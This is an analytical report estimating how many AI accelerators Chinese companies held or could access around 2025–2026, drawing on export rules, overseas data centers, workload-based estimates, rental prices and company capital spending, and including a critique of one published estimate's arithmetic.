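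The 90-day grace period for existing services ends on 17 February 2027. Operators without a licence by then risk losing access to future exports, which matters most to those that want to keep buying Nvidia chips. Until the deadline, much of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate may remain in use. An estimate for spring 2027 will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Early effects

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, seems particularly exposed. It rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. That estimate comes from anonymous sources, and no such cutoff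 has happened, but it suggests that Moonshot could not quickly find equivalent capacity inside China.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model. The rule is unlikely to have caused that delay, because it took effect only in the second half of the month. One source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

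Rental prices have fallen only slightly. The Business Times cites an index by Liquid Compute in which the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Part of that fall may have come before BIS announced the rule. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liquid Compute's chief executive as saying that data centers in Asia were "trying to broker it into the US". If American customers take over the contracts, the chips will stay in use but will no longer count toward the total China can access.

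New construction may suffer more. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. Chinese companies may respond by spending more on chips in China.

### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use their overseas chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data between places. A reader commented that latency between China and a foreign data center should not hinder training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

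When a training run takes place inside a single overseas data center, the chips constantly exchange results with each other but do not need to wait for anything from China. Engineers in Beijing send instructions and read progress reports, and a delay of a tenth of a second makes no practical difference to either.

Moving the data is also manageable. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each, takes up 120 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in a little over a day. After training, a model with 3 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about 80 minutes to copy back to China over the same connection. Large video collections would take much longer to send, but a company could ship them on disks.

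There is practical evidence too, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot have all used overseas chips for training.

Latency is a serious problem if one run spans distant sites. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a round trip through optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds. Chips that exchange results at every step would spend much of their time waiting, and the limited capacity of long-distance links would slow them further. ChinaTalk's claim therefore holds for the whole million H100e used as a single pool, but not for the Johor cluster alone. With 600,000 H100e running at a third of peak speed, that cluster could do Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

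### Could the Chinese state direct these chips?

The Chinese government can put pressure on ByteDance, but it has no authority over Oracle or a data center in Malaysia. Suppliers can close an account, and the United States can now threaten their future chip purchases if they do not. The host country can also intervene. By 24 November Malaysia was advising data centers not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

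The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries, though they may not have obtained it. A sensitive project would have further reasons to stay in China. Its managers would otherwise have to put their data and the unfinished model on machines that a foreign company controls. Chinese data rules are also an obstacle, though a smaller one for a model trained on public text than for one trained on users' conversations.

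The strongest argument for counting some of these chips is that a training run needs them for only a few months. A company could start an ordinary commercial run abroad, copy the finished model to China, and hand it to the state before anyone cut off access. If the supplier stopped the run halfway, the company could use chips in China to continue from its last saved copy, though more slowly. This was easier before the November 2026 rule.

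Overseas chips could help a single run, but the state could not rely on them in a confrontation with the United States. They belong in an estimate of what Chinese companies can use in normal times. For an openly state-directed effort, it is safer to assume they contribute nothing and to start from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e in China rather than its 2.8 million, which includes chips overseas.

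## Workloads and rental prices: evidence from the demand for chips

Another way to estimate how many AI chips China has is to add up the work they do. If a chatbot produces 8 million tokens an hour on average and one chip can produce 1 million, the job takes eight chips running all the time. If each chip is busy only half the time, because few people use the chatbot at night, the operator needs sixteen. Repeating this calculation for every workload and adding the results gives a national total that does not depend on sales records or smuggling cases.

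Nick Corvino did this for ChinaTalk and got 2.8 million H100e, the same as the newsletter's count of chip supply. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later cited the two results together as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". The match is not strong evidence, because little of Corvino's figure comes from measured work. About 90% of it consists of chips that he assumes are idle at any given moment.

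### How much work there is

Corvino estimates how many H100e each kind of inference would keep busy around the clock. The total is 237,000.

| Workload | H100e running continuously |
|---|---|
| Businesses using models through their own software | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 |
| Recommendation systems, such as those of Douyin and Taobao | 30,000 |
| 300 million casual users | 1,000 |
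| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 |

The estimate of 50,000 H100e for Chinese businesses starts from American data. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than 1 trillion of its tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion, which makes at least 290 trillion tokens in total. Corvino assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, or 7 billion a year, so OpenAI needs at least 41,000 H100e for these customers. Corvino then adds guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. The Chinese estimate therefore implies an American total of 125,000, about two-thirds of which is guesswork. Corvino thinks the Chinese figure could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

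Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e does not fit other figures. At that rate, 300 million casual users each using 1,000 tokens a day would need nearly 16,000 H100e, not 1,000. Baidu's models handled 1 trillion tokens a day in August 2024, according to ChinaTalk. That would have taken 52,000 H100e, more than Corvino allows for all Chinese businesses at a later date. CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a December summary of brokers' research, puts daily use at 175 trillion tokens, apparently for the whole country. That would take 9 million H100e, several times what China can use.

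Chips must therefore handle far more than 0.8 million tokens an hour on average. One likely reason is that such totals include prompts, which a chip processes much faster than it writes answers. But Chinese services also handle far more tokens than Corvino's total allows for. At 0.8 million an hour, 237,000 H100e would process only 4.5 trillion tokens a day. Even if use grew fivefold in 2026, it would already have been 35 trillion a day at the end of 2025. The low rate makes the estimate too high and the low token count makes it too low, so the two errors may largely cancel, but no public data shows that they do.

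To estimate training demand, Corvino starts with DeepSeek's V3 model, which DeepSeek says took 2.788 million H800-hours to train. Corvino raises this figure by half, on the theory that Chinese developers understate their computing to look efficient. Corvino then estimates training at five large companies, ten smaller developers and five state or military-linked groups, and adds video, image and self-driving models. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted figure for V3.

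Corvino's total for all of China may be too low, since it equals about 1.4 Grok 4 training runs a year. Each run would take about 210 million hours on H100s running at a third of their peak speed.

Spread evenly over a year, 298 million hours would keep 34,000 H100e busy. Corvino assumes that training chips work for four months a year and are busy for 80% of that time, or 2,336 hours. On that assumption, China needs 128,000 H100e for training, which also gives some indication of how many chips could work on one model. If the chips trained for eight months a year, 64,000 would be enough.

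### How many chips are idle

Corvino then makes two allowances for idle chips.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Busy with inference | sum of the workloads | 237,000 |
| Installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 0.55 | 431,000 |
| Installed for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 |
| Total installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Total stock | 558,000 ÷ 0.20 | 2.8 million |

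The 55% is the share of installed inference chips in use at a given moment. The rest are idle until the daytime peak, kept free for surges, or between requests. The 20% is the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. Corvino drew both rates from conversations and other people's writing, and calls the total's dependence on them "dire".

At 10% instead of 20%, the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino also considers anything from 40% to 70% plausible for inference chips. Combining the extremes gives a range of 1.6 million to 7.2 million, which doesn't include uncertainty about the workloads.

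The last step also appears to count idle chips twice. If 20% of all chips are working, the total should be the number of working chips divided by 0.20. By Corvino's figures, that number is 271,000 H100e (237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training). But the calculation divides 558,000 by 0.20, and the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. The corrected total is 1.4 million H100e, half the published one.

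| Share of all chips working | Published method | Working chips only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Put the other way round, 271,000 working chips out of 2.8 million is less than 10%, below the bottom of Corvino's own range.

The 20% is hard to believe as the share of chips that companies had installed by the end of 2025, although that reading could justify the last step. It would mean that four-fifths of China's chips were in transit, in storage or awaiting power, even though most of the H20s had been in the country for at least eight months. If companies had installed 80% of their chips, 558,000 installed H100e would imply a stock of only about 700,000.

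The calculation may contain smaller overlaps too. Corvino says that developers switch training chips to inference between runs, but the calculation gives those chips no inference work. If they did inference for the other eight months of the year, they would replace about 85,000 of the 431,000 inference chips. The 55% also allows for time when a chip waits for its memory. If the 0.8 million tokens an hour came from a real service, that figure would already reflect those delays.

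### Is 20% a reasonable rate?

The most specific Chinese data come from the outlet TMTPost, as relayed by ChinaTalk. In the first half of 2024, China's AI computing centers offered 1.7 billion chip-hours and customers used 560 million, about a third. At that rate, 271,000 H100e in use would imply a stock of about 820,000.

However, 1.7 billion hours over half a year corresponds to only about 390,000 chips. Nvidia alone had legally sold China more A100s, A800s and H800s than that, so the survey must have missed a large part of the stock. TMTPost also gave rates of 40% to 60% for public clouds, 25% to 40% for government clouds, and generally no more than 5% for machines that organisations keep for themselves. These figures appeared alongside a proposal by Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud to move more computing to cloud services, which both companies sell. The 5% figure is especially hard to apply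 to a company like ByteDance, which has very large workloads of its own.

Operators do not all measure the same thing either. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, the data center executive Zheng Zheng distinguished the share of chips in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share doing useful work, according to Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). An operator might have installed 90% of its chips and rented out 70% of those, with the rented chips doing useful work half the time. It could truthfully advertise 90% or 70%, although on average only about 32% of its chips would be doing useful work.

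A single national rate for 2026 hides differences between chips. A rate of 20% seems too low for good Nvidia chips, which customers now queue to rent, but it may still be about right for older Chinese chips in remote data centers.

### What the agreement with the chip count is worth

The supply-side count includes about 1 million H100e abroad. Corvino describes the demand-side result as the "total Chinese AI chip stock" and applies the 20% to chips that China has bought. If the result covers only those chips, it should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, and it is more than 50% larger.

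Including the overseas chips does not help much. Companies that rent chips have little reason to leave them idle. If Chinese companies kept 26% of their million overseas H100e busy, those chips could do all the inference and training on Corvino's list, leaving none of that work for the 1.8 million at home. Either the overseas figure is too high or the list leaves out a great deal of work. Corvino names missing uses as a major weakness of the method, and the token totals also suggest that the list is incomplete.

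The corrected figure of 1.4 million is closer to the in-country count than the published figure, but this is not strong confirmation either, because its range of 0.9 million to 2.7 million would fit almost any of the supply-side estimates. The original match was not very surprising. If every rate from 10% to 30% is equally likely, the estimate has about a one-in-five chance of falling within 10% of 2.8 million, even if the workloads were known exactly.

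The units do not quite match either. For business users, Corvino counts the H100s needed to process a given number of tokens, while the supply-side count measures arithmetic speed. Because of their fast memory, about 42,000 H20s could generate as many tokens as the 50,000 H100e that Corvino assigns to these users, but the supply-side count would record them as only 6,300 H100e. The supply-side count also leaves out the other kinds of processor that run much of the recommendation work.

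A demand-side estimate is most useful for showing which kinds of work drive demand for chips. It suggests, for example, that a few heavy business users can create more demand than millions of people asking a chatbot short questions. It depends too much on the share of chips sitting idle to rule out many estimates of the stock's size.

The method also misses work that companies wanted to do but had no chips for. Corvino projects that if inference grows fivefold in 2026, China's stock will reach 11 million H100e by the end of the year. The stock cannot have grown that much, since Huawei, by far the largest Chinese maker, was on course to produce fewer than a million that year. Demand may well have grown fivefold, but companies had to get more work out of each chip, use smaller models or turn customers away, and rental prices usually rise when that happens.

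### What the rent of a server measures

Chinese companies commonly rent accelerators by the month, in whole servers of eight chips. CFi.CN reports that an H100 server in the Beijing region rented for 96,000 yuan a month in November 2026. Dividing by eight chips and 720 hours gives 16.7 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2.45.

Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that publishes reference prices for metals, began publishing them for computing power in July. Yicai's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) gives SMM's composite price on 20 November as 16.535 yuan per chip-hour, almost the same as the Beijing figure. SMM converts the rents of several Nvidia and Huawei chips to the equivalent rent for an H100. To make the rents comparable, SMM (2026) specifies a whole server, a lease of at least a month, delivery within two weeks, and a price that includes tax,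 the chips' electricity and a set amount of bandwidth. Two quotes that differ on any of these terms may still describe the same market.

The type of chip makes the largest difference. The table shows some quotes from 2026, with the last column adjusted for arithmetic speed.

| Server | Date | Yuan per month | Yuan per H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Ascend 910B2s | July | 13,500 to 15,000 | 5,000 to 5,600 |
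| Eight H100s, Beijing region | June | 65,000 | 8,100 |
| Eight H100s, Zhejiang | August | 76,000 | 9,500 |
| Eight H100s, Beijing region | November | 96,000 | 12,000 |
| Eight H200s | August | 140,000 | 17,500 |
| Eight B300s, short contract | 2026 | up to 190,000 | up to about 10,000 |

The Huawei price quotes come from SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026), and the August quotes come from SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). The B300 rent comes from CryptoRank's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch*, which repeats a Reuters report. An H200 rented for 84% more than an H100 in the same week of August, although each counts as one H100e, probably mainly because the H200 has larger and faster memory.

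Location affects rents because a data center in a remote province may have cheap power but few customers nearby. Subsidies can also keep rents below the cost of supplying the machines. Local governments in China have built computing centers with public money and offered data centers cheap electricity, so a low rent may reflect subsidies more than a surplus of chips.

The length of a rental contract affects both the price and how fast it changes. Between May and November 2026, the price of renting a B200 rose 28% for immediate use, 22% on a 12-month contract and 14% on a 24-month one, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which uses data from the price-tracking company Silicon Data. The rise for immediate use was twice the rise on a 24-month contract, so the market looks tighter in an article that quotes only the first figure than in one that quotes only the last.

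Advertised prices are usually higher than what customers pay. In July, the public price for an Ascend 910B server was around 22,000 yuan a month, while operators were quoting 13,500 to 15,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a gap for the H100 too, with a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour and transactions at $2.74 in the same week of October.

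### From glut to shortage

In 2023, China did not have enough chips to meet demand as companies raced to build language models. A planner at one large technology company told Chinese journalists that the company had paid one and a half to two times Nvidia's official prices, according to ChinaTalk.

A year later the market looked very different. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US* reports that the Financial Times found small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. Chinese journalists were also finding idle computing centers. Both findings suggested that China had more chips than it needed.

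Of 188 models that Chinese authorities had approved by October 2024, only about 10% were still in active training, according to TMTPost, though ChinaTalk warns that the figure is unsourced. Many companies had given up on building their own models, and users did not yet generate enough inference work to replace the lost training work. Cloud companies and telecom operators told the magazine Caijing that they had enough computing power for the short term but not for the long term. Some technical experts expected the lull in demand to last until about mid-2025.

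That forecast was roughly right. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), citing Chinese financial press, reports that H100 rents in China had risen 20% to 30% since October 2025. In the Beijing region they then rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026 to 96,000 in November. These increases come from different samples, so multiplying them is risky, but together they suggest that rents nearly doubled in about a year.

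Cloud companies also raised their list prices. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026) describes increases across the industry in the spring, and CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) puts the year's largest increase among Chinese and foreign providers at 34%. It attributes the increases to higher supply costs. More expensive parts can raise prices even when chips are plentiful, so list prices are weaker evidence of scarcity than waiting lists.

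Customers also face waiting lists. By August they had to sign contracts of one to three years to get the best GPUs, according to Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026), a Chinese business report. It cites figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, according to which demand for AI computing had grown 417% and supply 128%. In August SMM expected the shortage of high-end chips to ease in the fourth quarter, when telecom operators would start renting out Huawei's Ascend 950s. As of November, H100 rents were still rising.

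Rents have risen outside China too, so American export controls are not the only cause of the rise in China. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. That 38% increase is larger than the reported rise in China over about the same period. In November Nvidia said customers renewing long contracts for its Hopper chips were paying up to twice the old price, as Zhang reports in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (2026).

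Renting an H100 in the Beijing region cost about $2.45 an hour in November, slightly less than the $2.74 that customers of smaller cloud companies elsewhere paid in October. Export controls should make chips more expensive in China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent them freely in Malaysia or Japan, so they had little reason to pay much more at home. This kept Chinese rental prices close to foreign ones. The remote-access rule weakens that link, so Chinese prices may start to rise faster than those abroad in 2027.

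Purchase prices already indicate a tighter market than rents do. An eight-H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in late October. At August's rent of 140,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need at least 43 months to earn that back, before electricity costs. New high-end servers are evidently much harder to get than time on servers already in the country. CryptoRank reports that a crackdown on smuggling has cut black-market supply, and that some companies rent because they cannot afford Nvidia hardware or fear US sanctions if they own it.

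### How a shortage leaves chips idle

In July 2026, at the height of the rush for Nvidia chips, SMM found operators struggling to rent out Ascend 910B2 servers at 13,500 yuan a month. Per unit of arithmetic speed, that was nearly 40% cheaper than renting an H100. The newer 910C was in short supply at the same time.

The main obstacle was the chips' location, not their price. Interested customers wanted to combine the rented chips with machines in their own data centers, but the servers were in computing centers elsewhere and the operators could not easily move them. Ascend 910Bs make up about a ninth of ChinaTalk's in-country total. That total counts idle and busy 910Bs equally, and nobody has published how many are idle.

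Zheng describes the problem similarly. A data center built for inference may not suit training, and vice versa. Chips that are overloaded in the evening may be idle at dawn, and operators do not offer lower rates at quiet times to even out the load.

Some of the waste dates from the rush of 2023 and 2024, when companies and local governments bought GPUs without knowing how to run them. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud described "fake" 10,000-GPU clusters, whose owners have 10,000 chips but spread them over many data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. The central government responded by refusing energy quotas for most new data centers, and some local governments asked cloud companies to find customers for their idle machines. One industry insider in the TMTPost article that ChinaTalk summarises said they hadn't known there were so many GPUs in the country.

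That remark is a reason to treat industry opinion with caution, since people may be right about the chips they have seen but wrong about China's whole stock. Someone who tries to rent a thousand H100s and fails will conclude that China has few chips, while someone who visits a half-empty computing center in a western province will conclude that it has too many.

### Why rents do not give the size of the stock

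Chip rents depend on the number of chips relative to demand. A country with 5 million chips and work for 8 million will have higher rents than one with 1 million chips and work for 800,000. In China, rents rose between late 2024 and late 2026 even though the stock grew by well over a million chips.

China's spending on rented computing power is not a reliable guide to its stock of chips. According to the CAICT figures in Huxiu, Chinese customers spent 68 billion yuan on renting computing power in the first quarter of 2026. At June's price of 65,000 yuan a month for eight H100s, that would rent 2.8 million H100s for the quarter. The match with ChinaTalk's number is a coincidence, so it is not a third confirmation. A Tencent executive quoted by Yicai said that rentals make up only about 5% of China's computing supply. If both figures were right and covered the same chips, China would have 56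 million H100e, almost three times as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. The 68 billion yuan probably includes ordinary cloud computing and services sold along with the chips.

Single contracts are no easier to convert into chip counts. In July 2026 a subsidiary of the Guangdong company Hec Tech agreed to supply servers to a customer for five years for a total of 13 to 15 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). That is 217 to 250 million yuan a month, enough to rent 12,000 to 14,000 H200s at the August price or 128,000 to 148,000 Ascend 910B2s at the July price. A five-year contract should also have a lower monthly price per chip than either quote, which would raise both estimates.

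High rents make it less likely that China has a large reserve of good Nvidia chips whose owners have no use for them. An H100 server earns 96,000 yuan a month, so most commercial owners would rent out their spare machines. This reasoning doesn't apply to a military laboratory or to a company that wants to hide that it has restricted chips. Rents also don't show how many chips ByteDance or Alibaba use for their own work, because those chips never reach the rental market.

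## Company accounts: what ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can have bought

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies that publish their spending. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, but journalists often report its budgets. None of the four says how many accelerators it has. Their capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and land, gives a rough idea of how many they could have bought.

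### From capex to chips

The calculation multiplies three numbers and divides by a fourth:

capex × share spent on AI servers × accelerators' share of server cost ÷ price per chip

Alibaba's capex was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.53 billion) in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news page *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (东方财富网, 2026). Alibaba does not publish the other three numbers, so the table uses a low and a high assumption for each.

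| Factor | Low case | High case | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $7.53 billion | $7.53 billion | 1.0 |
| Share spent on AI servers | 40% | 70% | 1.8 |
| Accelerators' share of server cost | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Price per chip | $25,000 | $8,000 | 3.1 |
| Chips bought | 72,000 | 527,000 | 7.3 |

The higher price is about what an H200 costs, and the lower one is the average price that Huawei's revenue forecast for 2026 implies. Most of the spread in the results comes from price, since the high result would be only 2.3 times the low one if both cases used the same price.

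The gap between the low and high cases is smaller in H100e, because cheap chips are usually slower. The 72,000 H200s in the low case equal 72,000 H100e. The 527,000 chips in the high case would equal about 264,000 H100e if they were Ascend 950s, but only 79,000 if they performed like the chips that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, had made by the end of 2025. Knowing which chips a company bought is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how much of its capex went on servers.

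### A test on two American companies

Epoch AI estimated the share of capex that Microsoft and Meta spend on Nvidia chips, which provide most of their AI computing power. It used analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11%. The implied spending was about 30% of each company's capex in 2024, a share that had risen rapidly in 2023. That is closer to the low case in the table above, where accelerators take 24% of capex, than to the high case, where they take 56%.

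Epoch AI also sketched the reverse calculation, estimating Nvidia purchases from capex. For 2025, it estimated that Microsoft accounted for 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue and Meta for 11%, each about 15% below its main estimates of 21% and 13%. That gap is small compared with the sevenfold spread for Alibaba.

The Meta result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% based on its capex. The analysts' figures are also estimates, not purchase records. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000, but Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it did, and Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

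Epoch AI found Google and Amazon harder to interpret because Google spends heavily on data centers for its own chips and Amazon spends a large minority of its capex on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Alibaba has both problems, and Baidu and ByteDance have at least the first, so the good result for Microsoft and Meta is little evidence that the method works for these Chinese companies.

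### Why the method works less well in China

Capex can include chips outside China and leave out chips that a company rents. A server that Alibaba buys for a data center in Malaysia counts toward its capex but not toward the in-country stock. Tencent's capex doesn't include the B200s it rents in Japan, because another company owns them. The same capex also buys more chips for a company that leases its data centers than for one that builds them. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends most of its capex on equipment.

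Group accounts normally record chips that a company designed itself at roughly what they cost to make, without the margin that Nvidia or Huawei would charge. A billion yuan of spending in those accounts can therefore cover more T-Head chips than their market price suggests.

Grey-market prices would instead lower the estimates. At the roughly 750,000 yuan that sellers in mainland China wanted for each H200 in October 2026, the low case for Alibaba would fall from 72,000 chips to 16,000. ChinaTalk reports that the leading technology company that paid up to twice Nvidia's prices in 2023 bought H100s as well as legal chips, although US rules already barred Nvidia from selling H100s to China.

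Chinese companies often cannot buy the accelerators they have budgeted for, as a comparison with suppliers' revenue shows. Alibaba and Tencent together reported 132 billion yuan of capex for the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of ByteDance's planned spending for the year would add 50 billion. If 24% to 56% of that went on accelerators, the three companies would have spent between $6.5 billion and $15 billion on them. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in the whole year, or $3 billion a quarter, and Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China. The two suppliers' revenue from all Chinese customers therefore comes to about $5.4 billion, which is below even the low estimate for the three companies.

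Smaller Chinese chipmakers can explain only part of the difference. Much of the rest was probably for hardware abroad, equipment that had not arrived, or things other than accelerators. Converting all of it into chips in China would count many that had not been delivered.

### Caijing's count for 2024

In November 2024 the magazine Caijing used spending to estimate how many AI chips Chinese buyers had put into operation that year. It reasoned that companies mostly use capital spending to buy chips and lease land, and it sorted the buyers into three groups.

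| Buyers | Investment in 2024 (billion yuan) | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | over 130, projected from the first half | ByteDance and Huawei, which are not listed |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5, planned | China Unicom |
| Local governments and state-owned companies | at least 27.5, January to October | an unknown number of projects |

Caijing's estimate for the whole country was 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips, or about 207,000 H100e at the conversion rates for the H20 and the Ascend 910B. This fits the spending reasonably well, since at $12,000 per H20 and $16,000 per 910B the chips would have cost about 94 billion yuan, or 39% of the 242 billion in the table.

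Caijing also discussed a higher SemiAnalysis estimate of more than a million H20s and 550,000 Chinese chips, but most of the industry insiders it consulted did not believe that estimate. Later evidence favours the higher numbers. Nvidia's revenue implies that about 1.1 million H20s had been sold by January 2025, and SemiAnalysis now puts Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000. Caijing's calculation left out ByteDance, which may largely explain why it was too low.

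The same exercise would be much less reliable today. In 2024 most of the money went on one Nvidia model with a fairly stable price. Since then H20 sales have nearly stopped, components have become more expensive, and companies have spread their purchases over many Chinese chips and foreign data centers. Budgets are also much larger. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026, nearly as much as Caijing expected all three listed companies combined to spend in 2024.

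### Dividing up the stock at the end of 2025

A safer way to estimate one company's stock is to start from the number of chips that entered China and ask what share the company could hold. Two large orders are a rough guide to the four companies' combined share of Nvidia's legal sales. In 2023 the four ordered about 100,000 A800s, equal to roughly 80% of all A800s that reached China. In 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed about half of all Chinese orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500. If the four hold 50% to 80% of China's legal Nvidia chips, which total 440,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's figures, their share is 220,000 to 350,000 H100e.

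The table divides this among the companies and adds Chinese-made chips. The assumed shares of the legal Nvidia chips are 20% to 35% for ByteDance, 10% to 25% each for Alibaba and Tencent, and 3% to 10% for Baidu. The assumed shares of Chinese output, excluding T-Head's and Baidu's own designs, are 2% to 10% each for ByteDance and Tencent, and up to 5% each for Alibaba and Baidu. These percentages are judgements, and those for Chinese chips are less well supported because Epoch AI attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese customers collectively and leaves the division among them for later work.

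| Company | Legal Nvidia chips (H100e) | Chinese-made chips (H100e) | Total, end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 90,000 to 155,000 | 15,000 to 80,000 | 105,000 to 235,000 |
| Alibaba | 45,000 to 110,000 | 35,000 to 110,000 | 80,000 to 220,000 |
| Tencent | 45,000 to 110,000 | 15,000 to 80,000 | 60,000 to 190,000 |
| Baidu | 15,000 to 45,000 | 5,000 to 65,000 | 20,000 to 110,000 |

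The upper ends cannot all be right, because together they would exceed 80% of the legal Nvidia chips. The table leaves out chips abroad and smuggled chips. Even a tenth of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, 45,000 H100e, would noticeably change the figure for any one company.

### ByteDance

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, which cites a report by The Information. The table lists ByteDance first mainly for this reason, although its lead over Alibaba is uncertain. Chinese regulators then stopped it from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, so it may have had to install some of the chips it bought in older ones.

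ByteDance raised its 2026 capex plan from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), according to two anonymous sources cited in Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of them said that higher memory prices were part of the reason, so the extra spending does not mean a proportional increase in chips. The company could afford the plan, since its revenue for the first half of the year was $120 billion, according to anonymous sources cited in TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

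Under the high-case assumptions, $30 billion would buy 2.1 million chips, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026. ByteDance cannot have bought nearly that many in China. Under the low-case assumptions, the same money would buy 290,000 H200s, but ByteDance has reportedly received only about 10,000.

ByteDance now spends a larger part of its budget on Chinese chips. It has long bought from Huawei and Cambricon, and it recently bought "tens of thousands" of processors from Iluvatar, a smaller Shanghai company, according to Liu (2026). Iluvatar's chips average 0.18 H100e each, so 50,000 of them would add only 9,000 H100e.

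ByteDance is also developing its own inference chips, but there is no public count of them. Separately, it is developing a CPU with the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, says ByteDance hopes to have it in early 2027. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the rest of a server's work, so it does not belong in a count of accelerators.

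### Alibaba

Alibaba said it spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. If 30% of that went to Nvidia, the same share as at Microsoft and Meta, Alibaba paid Nvidia about $5 billion, enough for 420,000 H20s, or 63,000 H100e. It probably bought fewer, because Nvidia could legally sell it almost nothing for nearly half of that year. Alibaba also had Nvidia chips from earlier years, so the upper estimate in the table is 110,000 H100e.

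Alibaba's capital spending has since risen unevenly. Capex in the June quarter of 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). It then fell from 67.8 billion yuan to 50.5 billion in the September quarter, still 60% more than a year earlier. Alibaba attributes the annual increase to factors including more computing capacity, higher prices for chip components, extra CPUs for AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Only the added computing capacity necessarily means more accelerators.

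T-Head gives Alibaba a source of chips that Tencent lacks. The table assumes that Alibaba kept between half and all of the 70,500 H100e that ChinaTalk counts for T-Head. Alibaba's accounts do not narrow this range, because its results for the June quarter, *2026年六月底止季度業績公告* (2026), merge T-Head with the cloud business into a single reporting unit.

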